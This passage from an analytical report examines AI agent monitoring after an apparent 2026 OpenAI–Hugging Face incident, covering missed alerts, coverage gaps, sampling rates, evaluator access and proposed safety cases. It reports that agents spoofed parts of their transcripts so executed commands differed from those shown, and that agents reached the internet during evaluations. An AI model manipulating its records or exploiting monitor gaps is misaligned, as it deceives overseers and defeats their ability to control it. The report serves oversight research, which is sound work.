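In the 27 June alert, the tool flagged real misbehaviour and people decided not to stop it, so neither coverage nor detection failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The lack of a reasoning monitor was a gap in coverage. The 11 days from 8 July, when agents reached the internet, to the alert on 19 July are harder to classify. Security tools may have received the relevant data without flagging it, or may not have received it. OpenAI's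 plan to add sensors and a common baseline of monitoring across its research environments suggests that at least part of the problem was coverage.

OpenAI has since run its automatic reviewer on some of the recorded sessions. In these preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session. The results are encouraging about detection, but they don't show whether a monitor would have been connected or whether anyone would have acted on its alerts, and neither happened reliably in the summer of 2026.

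The incident also shows that a complete transcript can still be misleading. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had spoofed parts of the record, all on a small scale, so that the command that ran was different from the one shown. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements could be true if the logs correctly recorded what the agents submitted while the environment ran something else. To check actions as well as text, an operator needs a second record from the machine that executes the commands, stored where the agent can't change it.

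### OpenAI's expansion of monitoring

OpenAI described the scope of its monitoring several times in the following months.

| Date in 2026 | Scope described by OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 18 August | Required for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of Astra with tools |
| 26 August | Goal of covering every workload in which a model is connected to tools |
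| 29 October | All frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, and internal Codex use |
| 18 November | Most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools |

The October entry is based on Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, and the November entry on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Employees' agents on the Responses API, where the evaluators had found the largest gap, should now be covered. Monitoring "most" settings could still miss a large share of traffic, because some settings may carry far more requests than others. The statements describe where monitors should run, but checking how often they ran would require a count of their verdicts.

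The new rules also address the failed response: staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. OpenAI's technical report describes this rule for its reasoning monitors, so it might not have applied to the 27 June alert, which came from a security tool. OpenAI is also working on infrastructure that would stop an evaluation if nobody answers the page. The same plan includes automated probers that regularly test whether controls work, much like the test cases above.

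NDTV Profit describes another safeguard, which sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the first-stage probes don't flag. If the probes missed 60 misbehaving sessions, there would be a 95% chance that at least one reached the reviewing model. Frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic go straight to the reviewing model.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration. The guidelines recommend write-once storage for agents' transcripts, live monitoring and an alert system that can pause a run automatically. According to The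 Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. A company could therefore follow them in full and still have an unmonitored batch endpoint.

### What outside evaluators can verify

An operator's coverage figure is more credible if someone outside the company can check the counts behind it. Rein and Kaufman had access to OpenAI's code, the monitors' prompts and configuration details, and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. Their findings cover the system up to and including 21 July, so they don't confirm the later expansion. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but Rein and Kaufman haven't verified this.

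The public also sees much less than the evaluators did, because they gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. But their data lacked a small fraction of the agents' activity, and OpenAI had to supply a broader set of transcripts after they noted in their second draft that the earlier set was incomplete.

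Anthropic has allowed similar access. In March, METR (2026) reported on a three-week test of part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring. METR found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched, but none that severely undermined the main claims in the company's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported figures on how well the company oversees its agents and described a plan for outside evaluators to work inside Anthropic and monitor such figures. Continuous access would be better than a three-week visit for checking coverage, because a software update can disconnect a monitor after the evaluators leave.

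monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose six claims that embedded evaluators could test. The first is that monitors cover all internal deployment contexts, and the second is that they would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control. Evaluators need different evidence for each, because they can establish the first from code, configuration and counts, while the second requires planted misbehaviour.

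The second claim may be getting harder to support. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for UK AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let operators monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. An operator could therefore raise coverage from 94% to 100% and still catch fewer harmful actions than before. Küsters warns in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that being able to detect misbehaviour in one agent's record is different from running a working alert system across millions of them.

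Küsters argues that the incident probably falls outside the EU AI Act's reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. If that reading is right, the Act lets each developer decide what coverage data to share for its internal evaluations.
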